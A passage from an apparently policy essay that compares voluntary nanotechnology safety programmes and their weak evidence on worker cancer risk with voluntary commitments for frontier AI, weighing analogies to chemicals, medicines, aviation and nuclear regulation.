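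The evidence on cancer varies by material. *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible* (Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues, 2025) reports that the International Agency for Research on Cancer rates one multi-walled nanotube, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans and considers the evidence on all other multi-walled nanotubes too weak to classify them. For some common materials, there are hardly any human data. *Impact of Respiratory Dust on Health* found no relevant epidemiological studies of workers who inhale manufactured nanosilica, and describes the possible health effects as largely unknown.

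Another problem is the time it takes to discover chronic harm. Kanno (2025), in *Carcinogenicity assessment*, warns that early research on a new material often covers only short-term exposure, and that findings on chronic effects come much later. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos. Someone who began working with nanotubes when the NMSP opened in 2008 had been exposed for at most 18 years by 2026.

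Small studies can also miss serious risks. If researchers followed 136 workers and none developed a particular disease, the true rate could still be as high as 2.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which would be a terrible rate for a fatal cancer.

The absence of a visible disaster is weak evidence that the voluntary codes worked. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that the codes greatly reduced harm. The chance of seeing no disaster by now might be 95 per cent if they did, and still 90 per cent if they did nothing, because few people were heavily exposed and chronic diseases are slow to appear. Learning that there has been no disaster then raises the chance that the codes worked from 50 to just 51 per cent. The low participation in the reporting schemes is much stronger evidence, and it suggests that the codes did not work.

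The absence of disaster also does not show that precautions were unnecessary. EPA's binding orders required respirators for many nanotube workers, and NIOSH recommended exposure limits. Some companies may have avoided the most worrying materials after reading the early animal studies. Nobody knows how many workers would have become ill without these measures.

Likewise, three years without an AI catastrophe cannot show that the White House commitments prevented one. In October 2026, METR thought the risk from misalignment at Anthropic was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and those limits did not come from any voluntary commitment.

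### Two direct comparisons of the fields

Maynard and Dudley draw a much more favourable lesson from nanotechnology. They argue that the field succeeded because scientists, officials, companies, campaigners and members of the public discussed its risks early. A 2003 US law committed the government to involving a broad range of people, and this cooperation helped produce partnerships and shared standards. In 2023, they found AI much more exclusionary. The White House had prioritised meetings with chief executives, and Senate hearings had relied heavily on technical experts.

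Maynard and Dudley's point about outsiders is persuasive. A nurse or a teacher may not understand how a model works but can often see what would follow if it failed. However, Maynard helped lead the effort he praises, as co-chair of a government working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. The two also judge success largely by whether useful products reached the market with public support. A technology can pass that test even if its makers tell regulators almost nothing about toxicity. The public may also have stayed calm as much from lack of interest as from good engagement.

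Marchant and colleagues examine biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI to find lessons for quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small systems for computing, communication and sensing. They draw 15 lessons, eight from biotechnology, four from nanotechnology and three from AI. They agree with Maynard and Dudley that broad engagement was one of nanotechnology's strengths, but they are much more critical of its voluntary programmes. Many had little uptake, and Diana Bowman, a co-author, had earlier concluded that the government reporting schemes failed to achieve their objectives.

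International bodies appear to have had more influence than individual companies' codes, which often disappeared quickly. ISO set up a nanotechnology committee in 2005 that has since produced 110 standards, and the OECD's programme generated test data on 11 materials. This work shaped how laboratories define and test nanomaterials. For AI, it suggests that shared test methods could outlast the promises that first required them. But ISO's committee dealt with products that stay the same long enough for it to finish its work, which is less certain for frontier models.

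Marchant and colleagues find soft law for AI necessary but controversial. They write that one can hardly imagine how much harm might have occurred without voluntary measures. This claim also lacks evidence about outcomes, because nobody has shown what would have happened without those measures. Their other conclusions are easier to support. They warn that hundreds of competing AI programmes cause confusion, and argue that voluntary measures will not earn public trust unless companies have to report on what they are doing.

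### Whether another analogy fits better

A critic could accept the nanotechnology record and still reject the comparison. Hundreds of companies, many of them tiny, had little to gain from joining the NMSP and stayed out. In AI, the main danger is that one of a few very powerful companies will break a promise when keeping it becomes extremely expensive. No nanotube maker had to decide whether to hold back a product that could change the balance of power between countries. Anyone who used the NMSP as a guide might focus on recruiting more signatories and simplifying the forms when the urgent question is whether a leading developer would stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched, leading researchers to produce data that fit it.

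The best reason to keep the analogy is that in both fields, companies control the evidence about their own products and can often say nothing without penalty. Having fewer and larger companies does not remove that problem, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. *From Nano to Quantum* argues more broadly for continuity between debates about new technologies, so that scholars do not start over each time. But its argument is about ethics, and similar ethical questions can arise even where companies' incentives differ.

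A comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear technology to draw lessons for AI and found that many of the lessons did not require the two to be closely alike. Some works use nuclear history as a warning. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Working out why a policy would not transfer can also teach something about AI.

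Other industries resemble frontier AI more closely in some ways. Large chemical companies are closer in size to AI developers than most nanotechnology firms were, and Responsible Care gives them a reason to accept outside monitoring. Medicines are another possible model. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that frontier AI suits a system in which a regulator must approve each product, because developers follow similar steps that a regulator could use as checkpoints. Such a system would also force companies to share information they now keep private.

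Aviation has few manufacturers and sudden, visible accidents. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that in 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, or about 1 in 500 a year for someone who flew 50 times. Safety improved greatly as the rules became stricter, although better engines and navigation must have helped too. But regulators could learn from each crash because no single crash threatened a whole country. AI models, unlike aircraft, can also gain new abilities when developers retrain them.

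Nuclear power is a better match for the scale of the possible harm. Some works in Hatz's review recommend that AI developers, like reactor operators, be required to show that risks are below a set limit before they proceed. Nuclear liability laws also address harm that exceeds a company's worth, often by requiring insurance or having the government cover part of the cost. The match is worse in other respects, because inspectors can visit a reactor and a thief can't copy it the way they could copy a model's weights.

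*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its model because the stakes are comparable and hostile superpowers managed to verify agreements. It also cites the AI community's familiarity with nuclear deterrence, but this familiarity doesn't make the comparison more accurate, only easier to explain.

Aviation and nuclear power are better guides than nanotechnology to how a government should regulate frontier AI. But the lessons scholars take from them mostly concern licences, inspections and liability, which all depend on binding law, so they provide little evidence about whether a company will keep a promise that no regulator can enforce. The nanotechnology programmes do provide such evidence, although the companies in them had far less to lose by keeping their promises than frontier AI companies do.
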